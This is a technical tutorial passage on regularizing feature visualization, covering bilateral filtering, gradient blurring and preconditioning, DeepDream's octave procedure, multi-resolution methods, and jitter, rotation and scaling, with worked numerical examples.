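x′(p) = (1/W) Σ exp(−‖p − q‖²/2σₛ²) · exp(−|x(p) − x(q)|²/2σᵣ²) · x(q)

The sum runs over the pixels q around p. The first factor is the Gaussian blur's weight, which falls with distance. The second, called the range weight, falls as the difference between the two pixel values grows. W is the sum of the products of the two factors, so dividing by it makes the weights add up to 1.

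Take this noisy edge, with σₛ = 1 and σᵣ = 20:

```
10    0   10    0   100   90   100   90
```

To filter the fourth pixel, whose value is 0, the program looks at two neighbours on each side and multiplies the two weights for each:

| Position | Value | Distance weight | Range weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to the left | 0 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| One to the left | 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
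| The pixel itself | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One to the right | 100 | 0.61 | 0.000004 | almost 0 |
| Two to the right | 90 | 0.14 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |

The products add up to 1.67 and the weighted values to 5.35, so the new value is 5.35 / 1.67 = 3.2. A Gaussian blur over the same five pixels would have given 32. The filter preserves the edge but still reduces noise. Far from any edge, values alternating between 0 and 10 become 4.6 and 5.4.

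*Bilateral filtering*, a chapter of an online textbook on computational photography, compares the filter with penalties by how strongly each neighbour pulls on a pixel. Under a squared penalty (β = 2), a neighbour that differs by 100 pulls ten times as hard as one that differs by 10, so the largest jumps are smoothed the most. In a single row of pixels at β = 1, both pull equally hard. In the bilateral filter, the neighbour that differs by 100 has almost no pull, because the filter treats it as an outlier.

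For colour images, the range weight should depend on the distance between whole colour vectors. Tomasi and Manduchi filtered a photograph of a red jacket against a blue sky, which had a thin pink line along the boundary. Filtering red, green and blue separately made the line more pronounced, while filtering them together, with a distance based on human colour perception, shrank it.

### Choosing the two widths

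The textbook chapter recommends choosing σₛ based on the size of the structures to remove and setting σᵣ just below the brightness jump of the edges to keep. It also suggests testing a new implementation by checking that a very large σᵣ reproduces a Gaussian blur and a very small one returns the image unchanged.

Image contrast usually grows during activation maximization, which makes σᵣ harder to choose. Tomasi and Manduchi note that σᵣ has to change in proportion to the image's contrast. If σᵣ stays fixed, the filter acts as an ordinary blur while the image is faint and begins to preserve edges only once their contrast exceeds σᵣ.

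The filter can also preserve high-contrast noise, just as it preserves edges. With σᵣ = 20, a row alternating between 0 and 100 passes through almost unchanged, because each pixel's nearest neighbours differ from it too much to get significant weight, and the next ones match it exactly. The filter can suppress such a pattern only while its contrast is low, which is a reason to start from weak noise and keep the gradient steps small compared with σᵣ.

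Isolated bright or dark pixels are a related problem because they have few similar neighbours to average with. To address this, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, used a "switching" bilateral filter, which compares each pixel with the median of its close neighbours and replaces only those it classifies as noise. They found that it smoothed the images too drastically when applied to a small network trained to recognize artificial lesions in brain scans. TV denoising had a subtler effect, most noticeable in high-contrast areas. Eitel and colleagues suggest that low pixel values in the background may have caused the excessive smoothing. That would fit the arithmetic above, since differences well below σᵣ get the full blur.

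### What the bilateral filter still loses

A bilateral filter preserves high-contrast detail and smooths away faint detail. With σₛ = 3 pixels and σᵣ = 50 on a scale of about 0 to 255, Tomasi and Manduchi removed most of the fine texture from a photograph while its contours stayed crisp. In another photograph, a kitten's whiskers stayed sharp although they were much thinner than the filter's window, because they contrasted strongly with the background. The texture of fur, skin and fabric consists mostly of faint differences, which the filter smooths away as it does noise.

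Applying the bilateral filter repeatedly removes more detail. After five passes, Tomasi and Manduchi got an image that looked like a cartoon, with its edges intact and most of its shading gone. Paris and colleagues describe the same tendency towards patches of constant colour. In their example, the border of a roof survives and the tiles disappear. They also mention a "staircase effect", in which the filter sharpens some edges too much. Photographers often apply the filter once, but activation maximization may apply it hundreds of times. The gradient keeps restoring some of the shading, but flat, poster-like areas in the final image may still come from the filter and be weak evidence about the unit.

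### Recognizing too much smoothing

An over-smoothed image has washed-out colours and edges several pixels wide. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a wide blur or a high TV weight often produced a single blurry object in the centre of the image. Such an image can look better organized than a less smoothed one, so the loss of detail is easy to overlook.

A soft image does not prove that the smoothing was too strong, because some units respond to soft patterns. Eitel and colleagues trained one network to detect square lesions with sharp edges and another to detect round lesions with soft edges, and both reached over 99 percent accuracy. The images from the first network showed sharp-edged rectangles, while those from the second showed rounder patterns with softer edges. Comparing several units or networks under identical settings helps separate the effect of the smoothing from what the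 units detect.

Mahendran and Vedaldi checked this more quantitatively on images they had reconstructed from the activations of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier. They compared the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels in the reconstructions with those in the 100 original photographs. Weak regularization gave the closest match for early layers. Intermediate layers needed stronger regularization, and the strength made little difference for the deepest layers. Strong regularization also made reconstructions from early layers much less accurate but hardly affected those from deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore weighted the activations 300 times as heavily, relative to the regularizers, when reconstructing from the first three convolutional layers as when reconstructing from the fully connected layers at the end. These reconstructions can be compared with the original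 photographs. Activation maximization has no original image to compare against, so missing detail is harder to notice.

Blur can misrepresent early units because fine patterns can make up much of what they detect. Suppose a first-layer filter responds equally to broad bands at f = 0.05 and fine stripes at f = 0.25. By the table above, blurring at every step with σ = 1 leaves the stripes at about 2 percent of the strength of the bands. A researcher would see only the bands and conclude that the unit ignores fine detail. If the unit responded only to the stripes, the blur would make them fainter without changing the pattern, and raising the display contrast would recover it.

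The same risk applies to texture detectors in deeper layers. *Feature Visualization* describes a GoogLeNet unit whose optimized image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. More optimized images and photographs from the dataset showed that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Heavy smoothing would tend to remove the fur and keep the eyes and curves, which favours the wrong interpretation. For a unit like this, it is worth repeating the run with a narrower blur or a lower TV weight to see whether a texture appears, even if the image becomes noisier.

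## Smoothing the gradient and working from coarse to fine

Blurring the image at every step weakens real edges as well as noise. A gentler way to favour coarse structure is to smooth the gradient before adding it to the image. Another is to optimize a small image first and then enlarge it, so that large shapes form before the image has room for fine detail. Some programs do both.

### Filtering the gradient instead of the image

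If the gradient contains the same amount G of some frequency at every step, blurring the image makes that frequency level off at hηG/(1 − h), where h is the share that one blur lets through. If the loop blurs the gradient instead, the image after n steps contains

nηhG

of that frequency, and the amount keeps growing for as long as the run lasts. For a blur with σ = 1, in units of ηG:

| Frequency f | Blurred gradient, 100 steps | Blurred gradient, 1,000 steps | Blurred image, final strength |
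|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 952 | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 82 | 821 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 29 | 291 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.007 |

With blurred gradients, a wave at f = 0.05 stays about 132 times as strong as one at f = 0.5, and both grow stronger as the run gets longer.

When the gradient changes with the image, as a real unit's does, blurring the gradient and blurring the image also differ in where the ascent ends. Take a unit whose activation is highest when each frequency in the image has strength c, and whose gradient is c − x, where x is the current strength. With blurred gradients and η = 0.1, a wave at f = 0.05 gets halfway to c in 7 steps and a wave at f = 0.5 in about 960, but both eventually reach c. With a blurred image, they stop at 66 percent and 0.07 percent of c, however long the run. Blurring the gradient doesn't move the objective's optima, because the filtered gradient is zero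 only where the original gradient is zero, provided the filter lets through at least a little of every frequency.

*Feature Visualization* describes gradient blurring as ordinary gradient ascent in a stretched space. If we write the strength of a frequency as X = √h · z and optimize z instead of X, the gradient with respect to z is √h · G. A step then changes z by η√h · G and X by ηhG, which is the same change in X that the blur produces. At f = 0.5, √h is 0.085, so z has to move almost 12 units to change X by one. Optimizing the Fourier coefficients of an image, with its colours decorrelated, is another form of preconditioning.

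### Acceleration or regularization?

A gradient filter can change how quickly the search climbs and, because a deep unit's activation can have many local peaks, which peak a run reaches. Olah and colleagues got much better images with preconditioning but could not tell whether the speed or the choice of peak was responsible. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns when they turned off every other regularizer.

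That second observation fits both explanations. A run that stops after a few thousand steps would show faint high frequencies even if the filter had only slowed their growth. In the example above, a 100-step run leaves the wave at f = 0.5 at 7 percent of c. The number of steps therefore also acts as a regularization setting, and researchers comparing units should keep it fixed.

### A direct comparison

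Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared smoothing the update with smoothing the image. They borrow their terms from image registration, the task of warping one image to line up with another. Smoothing the image is "elastic", smoothing the update is "fluid", and doing both is "fluid-elastic":

x ← Kₑ ∗ (x + η K_f ∗ ∂a/∂x)

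Kₑ and K_f are the two filters, and ∗ means applying a filter. The fluid scheme filters each update once, whereas the elastic scheme filters it again at every step, so an update from k steps ago has been blurred k times. This is equivalent to a single blur of width σ√k. With σ = 1, the oldest contributions to a 100-step image have been blurred by a width of ten pixels.

Baust and colleagues also propose replacing the Gaussian with a Sobolev filter. Along one row of pixels, it passes a share 1/(1 + 4γ sin²(πf)) of each frequency f, where γ sets the filter's strength. At γ = 0.5 it almost matches a Gaussian with σ = 1 at low frequencies, but it passes more of the high ones. It passes 50 percent at f = 0.25 and 33 percent at f = 0.5, while the Gaussian passes 29 and 0.7 percent. Edges depend on those frequencies, so they should come out sharper.

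For the "king crab" class of VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, Baust and colleagues ran 160 steps with 11 × 11 filters, shifting the image by at most two pixels. The Sobolev filter gave crisper images than the Gaussian. The fluid scheme produced only fine details, while the elastic and fluid-elastic schemes produced both coarse and fine structure, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The images with coarse structure also showed people holding the crab, which reflects a bias in the ImageNet photographs, like the arms on the dumbbells.

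They then repeated the comparison on the "daisy" class with VGG19 and two newer classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Adding jitter and three image sizes brought no significant improvement. But the sizes were only 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the original, so this is little evidence about whether starting from a much smaller image would help.

Their one numerical test used reconstruction instead of activation maximization. They took one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, reconstructed it from a late layer of one network, and asked the other network to classify the result. These are the shares it classified correctly:

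| Regularizer | From VGG19, classified by DenseNet121 | From DenseNet121, classified by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Fluid, Sobolev filter | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Fluid-elastic, Sobolev filter | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Smoothing the image as well as the update reduced the number of correct answers by two-thirds in one direction and more than doubled it in the other, so neither scheme is better in general. Baust and colleagues attribute the difference to network depth, since VGG19 is relatively shallow. The result resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that deep layers tolerate stronger regularization. It may not carry over to activation maximization, which uses a single number from the network instead of a whole layer of activations.

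### DeepDream

DeepDream starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the optimization makes it look more like one, the layer responds more strongly, and eventually a detailed bird appears.

The published notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximizes the L2 norm of all the activations in one layer of GoogLeNet, by default a layer in the middle of the network. The gradient of this objective weights each neuron by its activation. A neuron at 4 gets four times the weight of a neuron at 1, so the updates tend to favor patterns that are already strong.

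The notebook works through four image sizes, called octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. Its example is a photograph of the sky measuring 575 × 1024 pixels. Dividing both sides by 1.4 and rounding gives 411 × 731, then 294 × 522, then 210 × 373. With the default values, the whole procedure is:

```
detail = zeros, at 210 x 373
for each size, smallest first:
    base   = the photograph shrunk to this size
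    detail = detail enlarged to this size
    x      = base + detail
    repeat 10 times:
        shift x at random by up to 32 pixels each way
        g = gradient of the layer's L2 norm
        x = x + 1.5 * g / average(|g|)
        shift x back
        clip x to the range 0 to 255
    detail = x - base
return x
```

Dividing the gradient by its average size makes each step change a colour value by 1.5 brightness levels on average, so ten steps can change it by at most 15 levels on average.

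The variable `detail` holds only what the optimization has added. At each new size, the program enlarges `detail` and adds it to a fresh copy of the photograph, which has lost only what shrinking it to that size removed. Enlarging softens an image, so enlarging the whole image each time would soften the photograph too.

Patterns from the smallest octave grow by a factor of about 2.7 by the time the image is finished. The finest pattern possible in that octave alternates at every pixel, or 0.5 cycles per pixel, which becomes 0.18 cycles per pixel in the finished image.

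| Octave | Image size | Pixels | Finest pattern, measured in the final image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 × 373 | 78,330 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 294 × 522 | 153,468 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 411 × 731 | 300,441 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 575 × 1024 | 588,800 | 0.50 |

The first octave thus cannot produce the finest noise of the final image, although the last one can. A neuron also responds to a window with a fixed number of pixels. An eye 40 pixels wide in the first octave becomes about 110 pixels wide in the last, where the optimization can add lashes and a highlight. Running all 40 steps at full size would not provide these large shapes to build on, and would process about twice as many pixels.

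In the *Inceptionism* post, Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that optimizing from noise works poorly without a prior that makes neighbouring pixels correlated. The notebook contains no blur or smoothness penalty, but enlarging the image partly provides this correlation because interpolation makes neighbouring pixels similar.

The choice of layer affects the result more than any of these settings. Higher layers add complex features and sometimes whole objects, while lower layers add strokes and textures. The notebook can also take a second photograph as a guide. At each position, the optimization then strengthens the features of the guide that best match what is already there.

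Another cell runs the program on its own output 100 times, enlarging the central 95 percent of the picture to fill the frame after each round. By the last round, the frame covers an area about six pixels wide in the original photograph, so almost everything visible comes from the network and the procedure. Some patterns appear much more often than others. The notebook compares this to basins of attraction, the regions from which a search reaches the same peak. The most frequent patterns therefore may not be the ones the layer detects most often in photographs.

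Google archived the code of Mordvintsev and colleagues in December 2023, but its settings have changed little in later versions. *Deep Dream*, an example program for the Keras programming library, still enlarges the image by a factor of 1.4 from one size to the next. It runs 20 steps at each of three sizes and maximizes a weighted mixture of four layers.

### Narrowing the blur as the image grows

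Øygard combined growing image sizes with a blur that weakens during the run. The code in *deepdraw mixing classes* blurs the image, not the gradient, and Baust and colleagues classify the method as image smoothing. The program starts with a 350 × 350 pixel canvas and enlarges it twice by a factor of 1.2. At each step it optimizes a randomly placed 224 × 224 crop, the input size of GoogLeNet.

| Stage | Canvas | Steps | Blur width σ | Share of f = 0.5 left by one blur, start to end |
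|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 × 350 | 190 | 2.5 to 0.78 | almost 0 to 10% |
| 2 | 420 × 420 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.78 | 3% to 10% |
| 3 | 504 × 504 | 150 | 0.94 to 0.44 | 3% to 74% |
| 4 | 504 × 504 | 10 | 0.44 to 0.30 | 74% to 98% |

Early in the run, only broad shapes remain, because one blur with σ = 2.5 leaves 29 percent of a wave at f = 0.1. The last ten steps hardly blur, so edges can sharpen. Each enlargement makes the shapes on the canvas 1.2 times as wide, so the blur width goes back up by the same factor, from 0.78 to 0.94.

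For the last two stages, the program also changes its target from GoogLeNet's final classifier to the two extra classifiers attached to earlier layers. Optimizing for the final classifier produces the overall shape, and optimizing for the earlier ones adds detail. An image made this way does not maximize any single unit, so a researcher who wants to study one class output should keep the same target throughout.

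A small object may never form in the first stage if the blur there, with σ at 2.5, is too wide for it. The later stages start from the first stage's output, so they then refine something else.

### Giving every scale an equal step

Mordvintsev returned to gradient filtering in a 2016 notebook, which izgzhen (2018) reposted as *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. The notebook visualizes single channels of GoogLeNet from grey, slightly noisy images, using each channel's output before the activation function so that a negative starting value doesn't stop the gradient. Optimizing at three sizes (224, 313 and 438 pixels wide) looked better than optimizing at one, but high frequencies still dominated. A smoothness penalty would suppress them until the low frequencies caught up, but would take many more steps, so the notebook strengthens the low frequencies of the gradient instead.

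The program splits the gradient with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way to separate an image into bands of fine and coarse detail. It blurs the gradient and keeps every second pixel in each direction, which halves the width and height. It then enlarges this small version and subtracts it from the original, which leaves the finest band. Repeating the process on the small version gives the next band. Four splits of a 224-pixel gradient give bands at 224, 112, 56 and 28 pixels, plus a remainder at 14.

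The program divides each band by its own root-mean-square size and adds the bands back together. Suppose the sizes of five bands are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, from fine to coarse. Dividing the whole gradient by one number, as DeepDream does, would leave the finest band 16 times as strong as the coarsest. Pyramid normalization gives all five a size of 1. Ten steps at each image size were enough for a smooth, colourful result.

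A Gaussian filter passes a fixed share of each frequency, but this normalization scales each band by an amount that depends on the current gradient. *Feature Visualization* compares the normalization to an adaptive learning rate. It speeds up the coarse bands, but it also gives a full-sized step to a band that barely affects the unit. Broad patches of colour in the finished image may therefore be mostly amplified noise. The steps also stay the same size as the gradient shrinks near an optimum, so the image keeps moving around the optimum instead of settling. Rerunning the program with fewer splits would show whether a large-scale pattern depends on the normalization.

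### Optimizing every size at once

Octaves fix the coarse structure before the fine detail. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimize all sizes together. Their image is a sum of components Pᵣ, each with r × r pixels, from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

The program enlarges every component to 224 × 224 before adding them up, and the tanh function keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

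Four pixels in a row are enough to show the effect on the gradient. Let the image be the sum of a one-pixel, a two-pixel and a four-pixel component, and let enlargement simply repeat pixels. The gradient for a component's pixel is then the sum of the gradients of all the image pixels it covers. Ignoring tanh, one step adds these amounts to the image, in units of η:

| Gradient | From the 1-pixel component | From the 2-pixel component | From the 4-pixel component | Total |
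|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A uniform change grows seven times as fast as an alternating one. The sum still rules out no pattern, because the largest component can represent any image by itself. By this reasoning, Direct Ascent Synthesis is a preconditioner, and high-frequency noise remains possible. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method avoids such noise, but the faster growth of coarse patterns is probably part of the answer.

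Their target is a direction in the output of CLIP, a network that gives matching images and captions similar vectors. They maximize the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Each run takes 100 steps and averages the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the image, each with random noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels.

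In a visual comparison, optimizing pixels directly produced an image that looked like noise. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models produced some structure, but only the full method produced a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker found that the several sizes work only in combination with the random changes, as expected if the sizes slow high frequencies without blocking them.

The power spectrum of their images falls roughly as 1/f², which they give as typical of photographs. In such a spectrum, every doubling of frequency contains the same energy. Mordvintsev's normalization, which gives each band of the gradient the same energy, pushes images towards a similar balance.

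In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that also accepts images, to find how early in the network a picture of Jupiter and the word "Jupiter" produce similar activations. For each of more than 100 concepts, they took the activation for the word, subtracted the average for 100 other words, and optimized an image to match the resulting direction. The images were 448 × 448 pixels, with 23 components at resolutions down to 8 × 8, and each run took 600 steps. GPT-5, which played no part in the optimization, then tried to name what each image showed, given its category.

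At the first layer, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and about 70 percent of the seasons. Recognition collapsed in the middle layers of Gemma, but not in those of InternVL 3 8B, another model of the same kind. Without the category as a hint, GPT-5 reliably recognized only the animals.

These results are less encouraging for visualization than they look. Wybitul and colleagues note that people would have trouble recognizing many of the images that GPT-5 recognized. Some images contain written words instead of a picture of the concept. The method also gives more weight to the centre of the image, especially early in the run, to encourage a single object there. A central object is therefore no evidence about how the model represents the concept. A failed image may mean only that the optimization failed.

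### Starting small in a model of the brain

The strongest numerical evidence for starting at low resolution comes from *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). TRIBE v2 is a model from Meta that predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex. It takes its visual input from V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video. Each unit that Bladon and Bent maximize is the average predicted response of one brain region. Neuroscientists already know roughly what each of the seven chosen regions responds to, so the images can be checked against that knowledge.

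Bladon and Bent optimize a still image and show it to the network as a static video. They subtract the average response of the rest of the cortex from the target region's response, because otherwise the images tend to excite many regions at once. A small penalty discourages high-frequency texture. They run the optimization five times for each region, from different random starts, with 3,000 steps per run.

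In the main experiment, the image has only as much detail as a 64 × 64 picture enlarged to 256 × 256. This constrains the image more strictly than a gradient filter does. No detail finer than 0.125 cycles per pixel can appear, however long the optimization runs, apart from slight distortions when the program maps values to the pixel range.

The images mostly matched expectations. Across four successive visual areas, V1 to V4, the patterns grew from small edges to curves two or three times as large. Images for the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds to faces, showed eyes, noses and jaws in all five runs. Images for area MT, which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images for the region that responds to scenes and places showed only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret further.

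To test the effect of resolution, they compared a run that started at 256 × 256 with one that went from 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 and then 256 × 256. Selectivity, measured as FFA's predicted activation divided by the average activation of the other regions, was 3.59 for the first run and 13.33 for the second. In greyscale, however, the three-stage schedule was not clearly better than staying at 64 × 64 throughout. The benefit may come from keeping fine detail out at the beginning, with little gained by adding it later.

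The ratio is also unstable, because negative activations in some regions cancel positive ones in others. In the main experiment, the best FFA image has an FFA activation of 0.339, while the other six regions average only about 0.006. The resulting ratio is about 55, mostly because the denominator is close to zero. The jump from 3.59 to 13.33 is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, and comparing the activations themselves is safer.

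Greyscale restricts the image further, since colour triples the number of values that the optimization can change. The colour version of the face image reached an activation of 0.343, compared with 0.339 in greyscale, but had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent conclude that the texture exploits quirks of the network, and they prefer the greyscale image. Removing the texture from the colour image and measuring the activation again would show how much the texture adds.

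A photograph of a real face, converted to greyscale, reached 0.080, and a line drawing reached 0.039. The optimized image excites the model's face region about four times as strongly as the photograph. The exact factor means little because the comparison uses only one photograph and one drawing, but the image is clearly an exaggerated face rather than a typical one.

Of the five runs for FFA, the one with the highest activation did not produce the clearest face. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing a representative image by eye instead of by activation. That makes sense for an illustration, but it lets the researcher's expectations influence the result, because someone who knows that FFA responds to faces will pick the most facelike image. Showing all the runs with their activations avoids this problem.

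## Jittering, rotating and scaling the image at each step

Unlike smoothing, which suppresses all fine detail, random transformations mainly suppress patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid. These patterns rarely excite the unit once the image shifts by a few pixels, rotates by a few degrees or changes slightly in size.

### Maximizing an average

Let t be a random transformation, such as a shift of up to seven pixels. The objective becomes

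E[a(t(x))] − R(x)

where E is the average over all possible draws of t, and R is any penalty. Shifts of 0 to 7 pixels in two directions already make 64 transformations, each needing its own forward and backward pass, so the loop draws one per step and follows the gradient of a(t(x)) for that draw alone. Backpropagation also runs through the transformation, so the gradient ends up in the coordinates of the original image. Any single gradient may point in a poor direction, but their average over the draws is the gradient of the objective.

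Momentum helps with this averaging because it carries part of each update into the next. Mahendran and Vedaldi set it to 0.9, so each update mixes the gradients from roughly the last ten shifts. When they reconstruct photographs, they turn jitter off after 300 steps and run 50 more at a tenth of the learning rate, which slightly reduces the reconstruction error without noticeably changing the images. They omit these extra steps for activation maximization.

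### From DeepDream to the stride rule

Jitter, which shifts the image randomly, entered this literature through Google's code. The *Inceptionism* post by Mordvintsev and colleagues doesn't mention it, but the notebook that followed two weeks later, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, lists it first among three tricks. The notebook shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, which allows 65 × 65 = 4,225 different shifts.

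Mahendran and Vedaldi credit the idea to *Inceptionism* and give it a formula:

jitter(x; τ)(v, u) = x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁)

Here v is the row and u the column. The two shifts, τ₁ and τ₂, are random whole numbers from 0 to T − 1, all equally likely. Mahendran and Vedaldi set T to a quarter of the layer's stride, rounded to the nearest whole number. The stride of a layer is the distance, in pixels of the input image, between neighbouring neurons of a channel. It grows with depth, because each strided convolution or pooling step multiplies it. For AlexNet, the rule gives these values:

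| AlexNet layers | Stride | T | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4 | 1 | 0 (no jitter) |
| Second convolution | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Third to fifth convolutions | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Fully connected layers | 32 | 8 | 7 |

VGG-16, a deeper classifier, reduces its input more slowly, so its first seven convolutional layers get no jitter at all.

The quarter is a rule of thumb, and other programs don't follow it. The DeepDream notebook shifts the image by up to 32 pixels, although its default layer has a stride of 16, for which the rule would allow only 3. Whether the difference matters depends on how the unit's activation changes when the image shifts.

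### A unit at a fixed position

Take a linear unit, a(x) = w·x, that looks at one fixed place in the image. Without jitter, its gradient is w. With jitter, the average gradient is the average of shifted copies of w. These are the copies for T = 2 along a single row, first for a unit whose weights alternate at every pixel and then for one that detects an edge:

```
alternating, no shift     1  -1   1  -1   1  -1   1  -1
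alternating, shifted     -1   1  -1   1  -1   1  -1   1
average                   0   0   0   0   0   0   0   0

edge, no shift           -1  -1  -1  -1   1   1   1   1
edge, shifted            -1  -1  -1  -1  -1   1   1   1
average                  -1  -1  -1  -1   0   1   1   1
```

The alternating pattern cancels completely, and the edge becomes softer. For this kind of unit, jitter has the same average effect as blurring the gradient. The share of a wave of frequency f that remains is

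|sin(πfT) / (T sin(πf))|

| Frequency f | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 94% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 77% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large jitter range therefore erases real structure. If a first-layer neuron detects stripes at f = 0.25, jitter with T = 4 removes them entirely, which is a good reason not to use jitter for such layers.

An odd T doesn't fully cancel the alternating pattern, because one shift is left unpaired. A fraction 1/T of the pattern remains, which is 33 percent for T = 3 and 3 percent for T = 33.

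The loop draws only one shift per step, so the cancellation is gradual. At T = 2, each step adds the alternating pattern with a random sign. If each step adds a strength of 1, the total after 1,000 steps is typically √1,000, or about 32, compared with 1,000 without jitter.

Jitter is a true regularizer because it changes which image is best, although its effect here resembles that of a gradient filter. The previous section used a unit whose activation is highest when each frequency in the image has strength c. Filtering the gradient slows the growth of the wave at f = 0.5, but the wave eventually reaches c. Jitter with T = 2 reverses the sign of that wave in half of the draws, so the unit receives a wave of strength c as c half the time and as −c the other half. The best compromise is a strength of zero, however long the optimization runs. At f = 0.05, the best compromise is 99 percent of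 c, so jitter barely affects the coarse wave.

### Units that tolerate shifts

Many units respond to their preferred pattern over a range of positions. A class output for frogs needs this tolerance because frogs appear in different parts of photographs. Jitter can remove noise from the optimized images for such units without softening edges.

A small example is a channel whose filter has the weights −1 and 1 and moves two pixels at a time. The unit adds up the filter's outputs, so it measures the total rise in brightness from left to right within each pair of pixels. Each row has nine pixels, and the network receives the first eight when there is no shift and the last eight when the shift is 1.

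```
ramp           0  10  20  30  40  50  60  70  80
step           0   0   0   0  80  80  80  80  80
alternating    0  10   0  10   0  10   0  10   0
```

| Row | No shift | Shift of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Step | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Alternating | 40 | −40 | 0 |

Without jitter, the alternating row scores as high as the ramp with only an eighth of the ramp's brightness range. With jitter, the alternating row's average score falls to zero. The sharp step and the gradual ramp score the same with jitter, so blurring the edge does not raise the score.

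Jitter also evens out the gradient of the strided filter from *Smooth Deep Saliency*, in which striding left a repeating pattern of 1, 1, 1 and −1. Averaging over the four shifts with T = 2 gives (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at every pixel. The filter would give 2 at every pixel if it moved one pixel at a time, so jitter restores the gradient's shape, with values a quarter as large.

Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly argue that jitter counterbalances the downsampling in the early layers by interpolating between pixels during the backward pass. In their example, AlexNet's "tree frog" class, the image made with jitter has larger and crisper structures. Jitter doesn't simply blur the image, because a class output tolerates small shifts. Although they compare images for only one class and judge them by eye, the result agrees with the arithmetic.

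DeepDream can jitter the image by as much as 32 pixels because its objective tolerates shifts. The objective covers every position in a layer, so when an eye in the image moves, it excites other neurons in the same channels.

Jitter optimizes the average score over shifts, so it does not guarantee that an image excites the unit after every shift. Suppose the channel above passes each output through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The alternating row scores 40 without a shift and 0 with one, for an average of 20, while the ramp and the step still average 40. But the alternating row has much less contrast. If an L2 penalty or a fixed norm held the alternating row to the same sum of squared deviations from its mean as the ramp, its contrast could be 5.2 times as high and its average score 104, so jitter alone would not remove it. This fits the observation in *Feature Visualization*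 that small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a more general regularizer for high frequencies.

### Rotation, scaling and the 2017 recipe

*Feature Visualization* adds rotation and scaling to jitter. At every step, its program applies the following operations in this order:

| Operation | Range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pad | 16 pixels | Supplies pixels for areas that the later operations would leave empty |
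| Shift | Up to 16 pixels | Breaks the alignment with the pixel grid |
| Rescale | 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05 | Changes the spacing of repeating patterns |
| Rotate | Whole degrees from −5 to 5 | Tilts patterns that follow the rows and columns |
| Shift again | Up to 8 pixels | Widens the range, with large total shifts rarer than small ones |
| Crop | The padding | Removes the added margin |

The article explains only the padding, which avoids artefacts at the edges. The other purposes follow from how each operation moves the image.

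Rescaling disrupts patterns that survive a shift. An alternating pattern with a period of two pixels can line up with a stride of two across the whole image. A shift moves the entire pattern by the same amount, so it may line up again after the next shift. Enlarging the image by 5 percent stretches 20 pixels to 21, which moves the pattern one pixel out of alignment over that distance. It then lines up with the stride in some places but not in others, whatever the shift.

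Rotation and rescaling also require interpolation, because most of the new pixels fall between old ones. A new pixel halfway between old pixels with values of 0 and 100 gets a value of 50. The finest patterns therefore lose contrast in the transformed copy, while broad shapes hardly change. A shift by a whole number of pixels needs no interpolation.

Rotation and scaling cannot replace jitter, because both leave the centre of the image fixed. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels, but a point 10 pixels from the centre by less than 1. Without jitter, grid patterns could persist in the middle of the image.

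Each published image took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.05. Five scales and eleven angles make 55 combinations, so a run uses each about 47 times, with different shifts. The images also rely on preconditioning, and the article reports that using it with the transformations looks better than using it alone.

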